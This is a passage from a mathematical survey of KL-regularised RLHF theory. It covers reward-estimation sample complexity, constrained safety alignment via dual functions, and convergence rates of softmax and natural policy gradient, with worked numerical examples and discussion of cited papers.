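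J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (largest |Δ|)²/(2β).

More precisely, the loss is Var(Δ)/(2β), with the variance taken under the Gibbs policy for some reward between r and r̂. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on a bound of this kind. Its lemma states an equality that omits a factor between 0 and 1, but the upper bound derived from it is correct.

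In the example at β = 1, if the estimate gives the third response a reward of 2.2 instead of 2, the resulting policy is (0.326, 0.253, 0.421) and loses 0.0048 in the regularised objective. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.0012, a quarter as much. Earlier analyses dropped the KL terms and added up the average absolute errors under π* and π̂. This gives bounds of 0.159 for the larger error and 0.077 for the smaller, which shrink only in proportion to the error.

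For the plain reward, a loss linear in the estimation error is unavoidable. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and the estimates are off by just over 0.05 each, in opposite directions. A policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward then chooses the wrong one and loses 0.1, about twice the error in each estimate. The Gibbs policy at β = 1 shifts its probabilities only slightly, and the quadratic bound limits its loss to about 0.00125. At β = 0.01, that bound rises to 0.125, which is worse than the linear bound.

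### From errors to sample sizes

The average of n noisy ratings typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. If the loss is linear in this error, keeping the loss below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² ratings. If the loss is the squared error divided by β, it takes on the order of 1/(βε) ratings. Ignoring other constants, at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 the linear loss requires a million ratings and the squared loss requires 10,000.

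This calculation assumes that the error is small on the responses the policy is likely to give. The exact formula uses the variance under a Gibbs policy, while the rated responses usually come from the reference policy. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, but the estimated reward for one of them is 1.5, and the reference policy gives that response with probability one in a million. The mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.00000225. But at β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy multiplies the response's weight by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and gives it 77% of the time, which results in a loss of 1.0.

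Zhao and colleagues exclude such cases with a coverage condition. For any two functions in a set of candidate rewards that contains the true one, the squared difference at any single response may be at most D² times the average squared difference under the reference policy. If the set includes every possible reward function, D² for one prompt is 1 divided by the smallest reference probability, which is 10 in the three-response example and astronomically large for texts. The condition is therefore useful only if the candidates are structured so that ratings of common responses also provide information about rare ones. For rewards linear in d features, a well-chosen reference policy achieves D² of order d, but developers don't choose their reference models for this purpose.

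Given coverage, their algorithm collects ratings twice:

1. It rates responses from the reference policy until the reward error is at most β everywhere, which takes on the order of D²/β² ratings.
2. It computes the Gibbs policy for this rough estimate, rates responses drawn from that policy, and refits the reward to all the data. This takes on the order of 1/(βε) ratings.

An error of at most β changes a Gibbs probability by at most a constant factor. In the proof, the rough policy's probabilities are within a factor of e⁴, about 55, of those that determine the final loss, so the second batch measures the errors that affect that loss. Coverage therefore adds a term to the required sample size instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100 and β = 0.1, the first batch is of order 10,000 samples whatever the final accuracy. Under another condition, which limits the ratio π/π_ref to at most C for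 policies near the reference, Zhao and colleagues get only a multiplicative bound, C/(βε). In the one-in-a-million example, C would be at least 766,000.

Both batches also grow with the logarithm of N, the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate reward, and with B², where B is the highest possible reward. If raters compare pairs instead of giving scores, e^B replaces B², which raises this factor from 100 to about 22,000 at B = 10. This is because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward differences, so comparing a good response with a terrible one gives little information about how far apart their rewards are.

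A matching lower bound shows that the 1/ε rate can't be improved in general. For any ε below 1/256 and any β below 1/4, every algorithm needs on the order of

min(log N/(βε), log N/ε²)

ratings on some problem. The upper and lower bounds concern data only. They assume that the learner can fit the best reward in the candidate set and then compute the Gibbs policy for it exactly, which for a language model is the hard part.

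### Offline data and a χ² penalty

Often developers have a fixed set of ratings from the reference policy and can't collect a second batch. The penalty then makes a difference. For the χ² penalty of the previous section, the same tangent argument gives

loss ≤ Var_ref(Δ)/(2β),

with the variance taken under the reference policy itself. Here the loss is that of the χ²-regularised objective. No coverage condition is needed to transfer the error from one policy to another, because the data already measure the right error. If the mean squared error falls like 1/n, so does the loss.

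In the one-in-a-million example, the χ² policy raises the response's probability only to 0.000016, and the loss is about 0.00001 instead of 1.0. But the policy would raise the probability just as little if the response really did deserve a reward of 1.5. A KL penalty lets the policy find rare, excellent responses, so it needs accurate rewards for them.

### Learning while collecting data

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage condition by changing how the learner chooses responses. After every rating, the learner refits the reward and adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, which is larger when the past ratings leave that reward more uncertain. It then draws the next response from the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward plus the bonus.

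With high probability, the inflated reward is at least as high as the true reward for every response. Then the loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the inflated reward, averaged over responses from the current policy. The same policy generates the next response to be rated, so the learner gathers data where its errors matter and soon discovers which responses it has overrated.

Regret is the sum of the losses over T rounds. The theorem bounds it by a constant times (d/β)·log(N·T), where N is the number of candidate rewards and d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a learner that has seen many responses can still mispredict the reward of a new one. Bounds for the unregularised problem typically grow like √T. The regularised bound grows more slowly because it adds up squared errors instead of errors. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors add up to about 198 over 10,000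 rounds, and their squares to 9.8. Dividing the sum of squares by β gives 98 at β = 0.1, which is still less than 198, but 980 at β = 0.01.

The paper proves this result only for numerical ratings, though it states that the result should carry over to comparisons. It also extends the analysis to H successive decisions, where the value of each state is again a log-average over the next decisions. This extension multiplies the bound by H², which is 250,000 if each of 500 tokens counts as a decision. It also requires assuming that the candidate value functions can represent each backward step exactly.

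Zhao and colleagues point out that Tiapkin and colleagues had already obtained the 1/(βε) rate in 2023 for learners that may explore freely and are judged only on their final policy. Zhao and colleagues also connect their own theorem to practice, noting that models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. That is consistent with the theorem but weak evidence for it, because those models had already learned a great deal in pretraining and a comparison with classic reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

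### What remains when β shrinks

These gains all apply to the regularised objective at a fixed β. Someone who wants a high raw reward, and uses the penalty only as a means to it, has to lower β as the target ε gets smaller.

Suppose a fraction q of the reference policy's responses score within ε/2 of the maximum. A policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, pays a KL penalty of log(1/q). The Gibbs policy does at least as well on J, so its average reward is at most ε/2 + β·log(1/q) below the maximum. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ε this way requires β = ε/(2·log(1/q)), and then

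1/(βε) = 2·log(1/q)/ε².

The formula again scales as 1/ε², with an extra factor. For q = 1% and ε = 0.01, β is 0.0011 and the formula gives 92,000 ratings, while 1/ε² is 10,000. The first batch of the two-stage algorithm is even larger, since D²/β² is 85 million for D² = 100. The lower bound leads to the same conclusion, because once β is below ε, the smaller term in its minimum is log N/ε², and the penalty no longer saves any data on the hardest problems.

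Shrinking β more slowly keeps part of the gain. With β proportional to √ε, the regularised problem needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 ratings, but the guarantee on raw reward is only of order √ε. At 0.001, the lowest KL weight Liu and colleagues searched, the faster rate helps only when the target for the regularised loss is below about 0.001.

Whether this objection is serious depends on why one uses the penalty. If staying near the reference policy is valuable in itself, for example because the reward model is unreliable elsewhere, then J at a fixed β is the right measure and the saving is real.

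### Safety constraints and the dual function

The log-average also appears when alignment has a constraint. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, maximise J subject to the requirement that a safety score g must on average exceed its reference level by a margin b. Let h = g − E_ref[g] − b, so that the constraint is E_π[h] ≥ 0. Here E_ref[g] averages over prompts as well. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the best achievable value of the combined objective is

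D(λ) = β·log E_ref[exp((r + λ·h)/β)],

averaged over prompts. This dual function is V evaluated at the reward r + λ·h, which changes linearly with λ, so D inherits convexity and smoothness from V. Its derivative is the average of h under the Gibbs policy for the current λ. If that policy is not safe enough, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises λ.

The second derivative is the variance of g under that policy, divided by β. With several constraints, the Hessian is the covariance matrix divided by β. The paper's theorem gives D a smoothness constant of M/β, where M bounds the length of the vector of safety scores, but the argument yields M²/β. The constant must scale with M² because doubling every score quadruples the variance. For M = 10, the safe step size is therefore β/100, not β/10.

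By the theorem, D is also strongly convex near the optimal λ if the covariance of the scores is positive definite there. The covariance is positive definite unless some weighted combination of the scores depends only on the prompt. This happens, for example, when one constraint duplicates another, and many pairs of multipliers then give the same policy.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates these properties with a small example. One response is helpful but unsafe, with reward 1 and safety score −0.7. The other has reward 0 and safety score 0.3. The average safety score must be at least 0, β is 0.05, and the reference policy gives the unsafe response with probability 0.3. That is the highest probability the constraint allows, so the solution is the reference policy, and λ = 1 produces it.

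The curvature of D is 4.2 at λ = 1 but only about 0.0000001 at λ = 0, where the policy gives the unsafe response almost every time and the safety score hardly varies. D is therefore strongly convex near the solution, but its strong convexity constant over the whole range is too small to be useful. The curvature never exceeds 5, so a step size of 0.2 is safe, and gradient descent from λ = 0 still reaches λ = 0.998 in eight steps.

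Huang and colleagues prove the general version of this behaviour, in which gradient descent takes some number of steps to get within a radius τ of the optimum and then converges linearly. β cancels out of the condition number in their bound but still has an indirect effect. In the small example, the region where D has substantial curvature narrows in proportion to β, so τ shrinks and the first phase can take longer.

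### One-shot alignment

Because D depends only on averages under the reference policy, one can minimise it before training anything. The algorithm, MoCAN, has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. Find the λ that minimises D on these scores.
3. Train the language model once, with r + λ·g as the reward.

Older methods alternate between updating the model and updating λ, or retrain the model for every new λ. A variant, PECAN, needs no reward or safety models. It first uses DPO to train one model for helpfulness and one for each safety property, then uses their log-ratios to the reference model as scores. It therefore requires at least two training runs before the "one-shot" stage.

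Huang and colleagues tested the approach on a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced, with one constraint and eight safety margins. The safety improvement computed in step 2 predicted the trained models' improvement well, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. As judged by GPT-4-turbo, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared at any given level of helpfulness. PECAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate log-ratios from the preliminary models.

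The estimated optimal λ stabilised with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. The gradient of D is a ratio of two averages, and replacing both with sample averages introduces a bias. A strict margin also requires responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the KL divergence from the target policy to the reference is 5, a typical response of the target is about e⁵ ≈ 148 times rarer under the reference, so 128 samples from the reference may contain one such response or none.

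The quadratic bound does not extend to the constraint. The paper's robustness theorem bounds both the loss in J and the violation of the constraint by terms linear in the errors of the reward and safety models. If only the reward model is wrong, the linear bound on the loss in J is looser than necessary, because both policies satisfy the same constraint and strong concavity again gives a bound of (largest |Δ|)²/(2β). Errors in the safety model still have a linear effect on the violation, because the constraint applies to a raw average with no penalty term. In the small example, suppose the safety model scores the unsafe response −0.6 instead of −0.7. The policy then gives that response with probability 0.333, and the true average safety score is −0.033. Halving the error changes the average to −0.016, so the violation also halves. Safety scores therefore need more data than helpfulness scores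 for the same final accuracy.

### When a network represents the policy

One-shot alignment relies on the Gibbs policy, which a neural network may not be able to represent. If only certain policies are available, D is still convex, because each policy's combined objective is linear in λ and a maximum of linear functions is convex. But D may no longer be smooth. Suppose only two policies are available, one helpful and unsafe, the other safe and unhelpful. As λ rises, the best choice switches from the first to the second. D has a kink at the switch, and no λ produces a compromise that just meets the constraint. The combined objective is also not concave in the network weights, so training may not find the best available policy. The agreement between predicted and measured safety in the experiment above suggests that these problems mattered little for one model and one constraint.

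Methods that update the policy and λ together don't need the Gibbs policy in closed form, but they can cycle away from the solution, as several methods did in the preference game without a penalty. In an unconstrained game with payoff x·A·y, if the step size times the singular value of A is 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps increase the distance from the solution by 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps.

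*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* counters this with predictions, much as the extragradient method does in preference games. Each round computes a provisional policy and a provisional λ, then uses the provisional λ to update the actual policy and the provisional policy to update the actual λ. If the policy's probabilities can be set freely, the actual policy and λ converge linearly to the solution. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition), and that the reference policy gives every response at least some positive probability p_min.

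In the paper's simulations of the small example, the predictive method converges and the ordinary one does not. Part of the difference comes from the step size for λ, which was 0.6. The KL penalty damps the rotation, and linearising the updates around the solution shows that simultaneous natural-gradient steps spiral inward when the step size for λ is below β divided by the variance of g, which is 0.24 here. Even at 0.6, the ordinary method converges near the solution if it updates the policy first and then updates λ using the new policy.

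For parameterised policies, the paper proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error e in each parameter update, through a residual with two main terms, one proportional to √(e/p_min)·log(1/p_min) and the other to e/p_min². If p_min = 0.001 and the remaining constants are of order 1, e must be about 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the residual below 0.01. For a text of 500 tokens with probability ½ each, e must be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is far smaller than the error of any sampled gradient.

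The proof also relies on the set of available policies being convex, but the paper assumes only that the set of parameters is convex. The set of policies a language model can represent isn't convex, even if its set of parameters is, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformer policies, even with exact updates.

The paper's experiment on Alpaca-7b-reproduced also departs from the theorem. It trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that clips large policy changes, and applies the prediction only to the logarithm of λ. With deliberately large step sizes, the predictive version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary version on both helpfulness and safety. This supports the claim that prediction makes training more robust to large steps, but it does not show whether the predictive version beats the ordinary one when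 the latter uses well-chosen step sizes.

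## As a function of softmax logits: smooth but not concave

The simplest way to study J as a function of the logits is to give each complete response y its own freely adjustable logit θ(y), so that

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses. Researchers call this the tabular softmax. Every policy with no zero entries has such logits, and adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. As a function of the logits, J has bounded curvature, which it lacks as a function of the probabilities, but it is no longer concave.

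### The gradient, and an example with two responses

Raising one logit raises the probability of that response at the expense of all the others. The chain rule gives

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − J(π)].

The bracket compares the penalised reward of y with its average over the policy, which is J(π). Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the gradient vanishes only if every bracket is zero, and this happens only at the Gibbs policy. J therefore has no inferior local maxima and no saddle points at finite logits. The difficulty is the factor π(y), which can make the gradient tiny even where the bracket is large. (The gradient is also small when the policy's usual responses all have similar rewards, which depends on the reward model.)

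Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. Fix the logit of the worse response at zero and let θ be the other one, so that the better response has probability p = σ(θ). The slope of J is

p(1 − p)·(1 − 0.1·θ),

which is zero only at θ = 10, where p = 0.99995. The second derivative is

p(1 − p)·[(1 − 2p)(1 − 0.1·θ) − 0.1].

The second derivative is +0.085 at θ = −2, so J is not concave. J curves upward below θ ≈ −0.2, downward from there to about 11, and upward above that. At the optimum the second derivative is negative but tiny, −0.0000045, so a strong-concavity constant for the region around the optimum is almost useless. The curvature at the optimum is roughly −β·e^(−1/β), so halving β to 0.05 shrinks it to about −10⁻¹⁰.

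### Smoothness constants

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the expected reward is 5/2-smooth in the logits if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A shorter argument gives a better constant. Along a direction v, the second derivative of the expected reward is the average, under the policy, of

(r − average r)·(v − average v)².

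The first factor is at most R in absolute value, where R is the range of the rewards, and the variance of v is at most half its squared length. The constant is therefore at most R/2, which is a fifth of the published constant when R = 1. Neither constant depends on the number of responses.

The entropy of the policy, which many reinforcement-learning methods add to the reward to keep the policy random, is also smooth, but its smoothness constant grows with the logarithm of the number of responses. For problems with several decisions in sequence, the constants also grow with the length of the problem. Mei and colleagues treat problems that never end, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective length. *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) treats problems that end after H decisions and names language-model training as an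 application.

The last column of the table is calculated for a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of A = 50,000, with γ = 0.99, H = 100 and rewards of at most 1 per decision. N is the number of possible texts. The entropy constants must still be multiplied by β.

| Setting | Function | Bound on L | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logit per text | Expected reward | 5/2 | 2.5 |
| One logit per text | Entropy | 3(1 + log N) | 3,250 |
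| One logit per token and context, discounted | Total reward | 8/(1 − γ)³ | 8 million |
| One logit per token and context, discounted | Entropy | (4 + 8·log A)/(1 − γ)³ | 91 million |
| One logit per token and context, H decisions | Total reward | H²·(2 − 1/A) | 20,000 |

All these bounds are finite, so a small enough step never makes J worse. In the two-response example, the largest curvature is 0.102, which allows a step size of about 9.8.

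### A Łojasiewicz inequality whose constant varies

Smoothness alone doesn't rule out stopping on a plateau, so one also needs a lower bound on the gradient in terms of the gap. For the expected reward without a penalty, Mei and colleagues prove that

‖gradient‖ ≥ π(y*)·gap,

where y* is the best response. The proof takes one line. The component of the gradient for y* is π(y*)·(r(y*) − average reward), which equals π(y*) times the gap, and the length of a vector is at least the size of any one component.

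Mei and colleagues call the inequality "non-uniform" because π(y*), unlike the constant in the PL inequality, varies with the policy. Their counterexample shows that no proof could remove this dependence. Let the rewards be (5, 4, 4) and the policy (2ε, ½ − 2ε, ½). For ε = 0.001, the gap is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, but the gradient's norm is only 0.0024. The gradient is small because the policy puts almost all its probability on two equally good responses and very little on the best one.

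The inequality still gives a convergence rate if π(y*) stays above some c > 0 throughout training. With step size 2/5, each step improves the expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient norm, so

new gap ≤ gap − (c²/5)·gap².

The amount removed shrinks with the square of the gap, so 1/gap grows by at least c²/5 per step, and the gap after t steps is at most 5/(c²·t). (The paper's main theorem omits the 5, but the lemma behind it has the right constant.) Mei and colleagues show that c is positive using an earlier proof by Agarwal and colleagues that gradient ascent eventually finds the best response. The constant c can still be very small, but if training starts from the uniform policy over N responses, π(y*) never falls below 1/N, and the gap is at most 5N²/t.

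Two runs in the paper show how much the speed of gradient ascent depends on the starting policy. Both have three responses with rewards (1, 0.9, 0.1). Starting from the policy (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), gradient ascent is close to the optimum after 100 steps. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moves toward the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

### Lower bounds

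Without a penalty, plain gradient ascent can't improve on the 1/t rate. If the best response's reward exceeds the second-best by Δ, the suboptimality gap is at least Δ²/(6t) for all large t, for any step sizes up to 1. With two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and a uniform start, the upper bound is 20/t, the lower bound is 0.17/t, and the true gap is about 1.25/t for large t.

The constants can be far worse with many decisions. In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 result by Li and colleagues that softmax policy gradient without regularisation can need a number of steps exponential in 1/(1 − γ). They add that nobody has proved a polynomial guarantee for softmax policy gradient with entropy regularisation.

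A KL penalty does not help the policy find rare responses. Training starts at the reference policy, where the penalty has zero gradient. Suppose the reference policy gives a response of reward 1 once in a million times, and every other response has reward 0. The slope in that response's logit is then about one millionth, so with a step size of 1, its probability takes several hundred thousand steps to double. A learner that relies on sampling also needs about a million draws to see the response once.

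### Why a penalty gives a linear rate

Mei and colleagues also analyse the expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The KL penalty needs only a small change to their argument. Let θ* = r/β + log π_ref, which are logits of the Gibbs policy. The gradient of J then has the form

β·H(π)·(θ* − θ), with H(π) = diag(π) − π·πᵀ.

H(π) is the Fisher matrix of the softmax. Let e = θ − θ* be the error in the logits, with its average subtracted because a common shift has no effect. A step of size η ≤ 1/β changes the error to

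new e = (I − ηβ·H(π))·e.

On vectors whose entries sum to zero, the eigenvalues of H(π) are at least π_min, the smallest probability in the policy. Each step therefore multiplies the length of the error by at most 1 − ηβ·π_min. Since the error never grows, no logit can drift far from its target, so π_min stays above some positive constant and the error falls geometrically.

The same facts give a Łojasiewicz inequality for the penalised objective,

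‖gradient‖² ≥ 2β·π_min²·gap,

which is the PL inequality with μ = β·π_min². It involves the smallest probability of any response instead of the probability of the best one, because the target now specifies a logit for every response, including the bad ones. But it bounds the squared gradient by the gap itself, where the unpenalised inequality has the squared gap. For small gaps this is a much stronger requirement, and it is the reason why the rate changes from 1/t to linear.

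In reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus biases the optimum away from the policy with the highest reward. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off after a first phase of length of order e^(1/β). In alignment, the penalised optimum is usually the stated goal, so the faster rate applies to the intended target.

How small the constant is remains the problem. For two responses and β = 0.1, with training from the uniform policy, the smallest probability along the way is 0.000045, reached at the optimum. Mei and colleagues give a closed-form lower bound for it,

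c = (1/N)·exp(−1/β)·exp(−4·(θ_max + 1/β)·√N),

where θ_max is the largest initial logit in absolute value. In the example this is 6·10⁻³⁰. The theorem then guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after more than 10²⁹ steps.

With a step size of 9.8 on θ, the gap falls from 0.431 to 0.0066 in ten steps and to a thousandth of its initial value in about 140. The sharpest PL constant for this run, 0.0000045, guarantees the thousandfold reduction only within 155,000 steps. This constant reflects the last stretch near θ = 10, where progress is slow but the gap is almost closed.

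### What the reference policy adds

If the reference policy is uniform, the KL penalty differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant. Otherwise, J is the entropy-regularised objective with a modified reward,

r′(y) = r(y) + β·log π_ref(y).

The results for entropy carry over, but with the range of r′ in place of the range of r. That range is at most

R + β·log(p_max/p_min),

where p_max and p_min are the largest and smallest reference probabilities. The factor exp(−1/β) in the constant c becomes exp(−R/β)·p_min/p_max, and the number √N in the last exponent is multiplied by a larger factor as well. The smoothness constant of J in the logits also grows with the spread.

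The spread does not always make things worse. In the earlier three-response example, with reference probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the modified rewards are (−0.36, −0.61, −0.30). Their range is 0.31, compared with 2 for the original rewards, because the reference policy disfavours the responses with high rewards. The worst case occurs when the reference policy prefers the responses with high rewards, because the penalty and the reward then both favour the same responses and make the optimal probabilities of the unlikely ones even smaller.

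### A response of 100 tokens

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens at each of 100 positions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, so the smallest probability π_min that any policy assigns to a text is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8·10⁻³¹. At β = 0.1, the PL constant β·π_min² is at most about 6·10⁻⁶².

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on L from the introductory table is 18. The gap is then guaranteed to shrink a thousandfold only after at least 2·10⁶³ steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the PL constant falls below 10⁻⁹⁴⁰.

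The guarantee would remain impractical even with a sharper analysis. At the optimum, the Hessian of J is −β·H(π*), and its weakest relevant curvature lies between β times the smallest probability and β times the second smallest. The true constant near the optimum is therefore proportional to π_min rather than π_min², which lowers the figure for two tokens per position to about 10³³ steps. The closed-form c is much worse than either estimate because it contains √N, which is about 10¹⁵ here, inside an exponential.

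Giving each token in each context its own logit doesn't help either. The constant in Mei and colleagues' inequality for successive decisions depends on the number of contexts and the smallest probability that training starts in any one of them. With two possible tokens per position, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ contexts, and the constant is again around 10⁻⁶². The theorem also requires a positive probability of starting training from every possible partial text, but alignment training starts from prompts.

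The linear rate holds for the tabular problem, but it gives no usable estimate of training time for texts, so it does not imply that training takes 10⁶³ steps. The PL constant reflects the direction in which J changes least, such as the logit of one improbable text. An error in that logit barely affects J, but the inequality requires every such error to shrink at the guaranteed rate. The tabular model also learns nothing about one text from another, whereas each update to a language model changes the probabilities of many related texts.

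### Natural policy gradient

The small constant comes entirely from the matrix H(π) in the gradient. Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of this matrix, and the update becomes

new θ = θ + ηβ·(θ* − θ),

up to a common shift. The error in every logit shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ηβ, however unlikely the response is and however many responses exist. For β = 0.1 and η = 1, the error falls a thousandfold in 66 steps. This is the mirror-ascent update in different variables, so one step is again enough for η = 1/β.

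The difference is largest on a plateau. In the two-response example, the better response has probability 0.000045 at θ = −10. From there, ordinary gradient ascent with the step size of 9.8 needs about 1,200 steps to reach θ = 0, while natural policy gradient with η = 1 needs seven.

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2020) studies the method for the entropy-regularised objective. The contraction above gives a reason to expect a fast rate, but it holds only if the learner knows the bracket in the gradient formula for every response. Ordinary policy gradient weights each bracket by π(y), which sampling from the policy does automatically. The natural gradient weights all brackets equally, including those of texts the model will never produce in training. When each text has its own free logit, no sample provides the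 brackets for those texts.

As with reward estimation, a learner can fill the gap by assuming structure that links common and rare responses. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves rates for policies whose logits are linear in given features. The rate is about 1/T after T steps under a weak condition on how well the policy covers the relevant responses, and linear under further conditions on the features and the coverage. Both rates hold only up to an approximation error that doesn't shrink with more steps. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the features describe the rewards of unseen responses, rather than on a tiny constant. Labbi and colleagues object that this kind of preconditioning scales poorly to large problems.

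### Replacing the softmax

Labbi and colleagues leave the gradient alone and change the function that turns logits into probabilities. They start from a convex function f and the divergence

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

For given logits θ, the "f-softargmax" is the policy π that maximises Σπ(y)·θ(y) − D_f(π‖π_ref). The training objective uses the same divergence as its penalty, which is called "coupled regularisation". The optimal logits for a single prompt are then r/β. Choosing KL as the divergence gives the ordinary softmax, with logits measured relative to the reference policy.

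Their main alternative is a family of Tsallis divergences with a parameter α between 0 and 1. As a response's logit decreases, its probability falls exponentially under the softmax, but under a Tsallis divergence the decay is slower and follows a power law. With two responses and α = ½, a response whose logit is 10 below the other's still has a probability of 1.5%, compared with 0.0045% under the softmax. The policy is therefore less likely to enter the flat regions.

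To obtain a PL constant that holds throughout training, Labbi and colleagues add a correction after each step, raising any probability that has fallen below a threshold. Because the penalty has an infinite slope at zero, this correction never lowers the objective for a suitable threshold. The resulting constant is exponentially small in 1/β for the softmax but only polynomially small for Tsallis divergences.

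The advantage matters most if the goal is the highest raw reward and β has to shrink with the desired error ε. The bound on the number of samples then grows exponentially in 1/ε for the softmax, but only polynomially for the Tsallis family, of order ε⁻¹² with the best choice of α. Both bounds also include a factor of at least (1/p_min)⁴. For the 2¹⁰⁰ texts above, this factor alone is about 10¹²⁰, so neither bound is useful for free text logits.

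In alignment, changing the divergence also changes the target policy. At β = 0.1 and α = ½, the curvature at the optimum of the two-response problem is −0.00027, about 59 times as strong as under the softmax, but the optimal policy gives the worse response 1.5% of the time. A softmax policy with a KL penalty has the same optimum at β = 0.24. Its curvature there is −0.0036, stronger than the Tsallis policy's, and the largest curvature is nearly the same for both. In this example, the better conditioning at equal β therefore comes from a less demanding target. The theorem doesn't cover a Tsallis policy trained with the usual KL penalty, because it requires the penalty to match the policy.

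Labbi and colleagues tested the idea by modifying PPO and found support for it in some control problems. On a pole-balancing task with noisy rewards, the modified version with α below 1 outperformed ordinary PPO, and the margin grew with the noise. On a grid where only one sequence of moves leads to the reward, α = 0.7 worked best on the harder instances. They didn't test language models, where vocabularies are far larger than the action sets in these tasks and training starts from a strong reference policy.

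### Sampled gradients

For gradients estimated from samples, Labbi and colleagues bound the expected gap of the final policy on the coupled objectives by a term that shrinks geometrically, plus a noise floor of

6ησ²/(B·μ),

where σ² measures the variance of a single-sample estimate and B is the batch size. (Cutting off long sequences adds a further error.) This covers the softmax with a KL penalty, and they describe it as the first explicit guarantee of its kind without preconditioning. The division by μ is costly. In the two-response problem the theorem's own μ is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Even with the sharpest possible value, about 10⁻⁵ when both logits are free, keeping the floor below 0.01 at η = 1 would take a batch of about 800 million samples.

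Without a penalty, the proof of the 1/t rate needs the probability of the best response to stay above some c, but an unlucky series of samples can push it below any given level. Klein and colleagues therefore compare the sampled run with a hypothetical run that starts at the same point but uses exact gradients. As long as the two stay close, the lower bound for the exact run also gives one for the sampled run. They choose batches large enough that the runs separate only with a small probability δ.

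The analysis also compares updating the decisions at all positions together, as language-model training does, with training the last position first and working backwards, so that each earlier position learns against a nearly optimal continuation. With exact gradients, the upper bound on the number of steps grows like H⁵ for joint training and H³ for backward training. With sampled gradients, the bounds are of order H¹⁰ for steps and H³⁰ for batch size in joint training, and H⁷ and H²⁰ in backward training. Upper bounds don't prove that joint training is slower, but a small simulation with H = 5 also favours the backward order.

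Klein and colleagues call their sampled bounds "far from tight and irrelevant for practical implementations". Even in the simplest case, with two responses, a single decision and a uniform start, the theorem requires 23 million steps with 2·10²⁵ samples each to guarantee an error of 0.1 with probability 90%. The theorem is useful as a qualitative result because it shows that softmax policy gradient can reach the global optimum from samples alone, without a penalty to keep the probabilities away from zero.

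## Log-linear policies and the full-rank assumption

With a separate logit for every text, training on one text teaches the model nothing about any other. Most proofs about alignment avoid this by describing each response with a vector of d fixed features, ψ(x,y), and training only the weights θ that multiply them:

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x).

Setting θ = 0 gives the reference policy. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe log-linear policies as perhaps the simplest concrete policy class and give two reasons to study them. The first is that the class covers language models in which only the last layer is trained. This needs qualification, because a real output layer is log-linear in each token, not in whole responses. The second is some evidence that fine-tuning moves the weights so little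 that a network behaves like its linear approximation, in which the features stay fixed.

### The usual assumptions

Proofs for this class usually assume that

- every feature vector has length at most C, often 1;
- θ stays inside a ball;
- the true reward is linear in the same features, r(x,y) = w·ψ(x,y);
- the Fisher matrix F(θ), which is the covariance of the features under π_θ averaged over prompts, has no eigenvalue below some σ > 0.

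When the reward is linear, the Gibbs policy is in the class, at θ* = w/β. The ball must therefore have a radius of at least ‖w‖/β, so β can't go to zero in a proof that fixes the radius. Nika and colleagues allow the reward and the policy to have different features, so they must separately assume that the Gibbs policy is log-linear. Their policies also lack the factor π_ref, so the policy features have to reproduce the reference policy as well as the reward.

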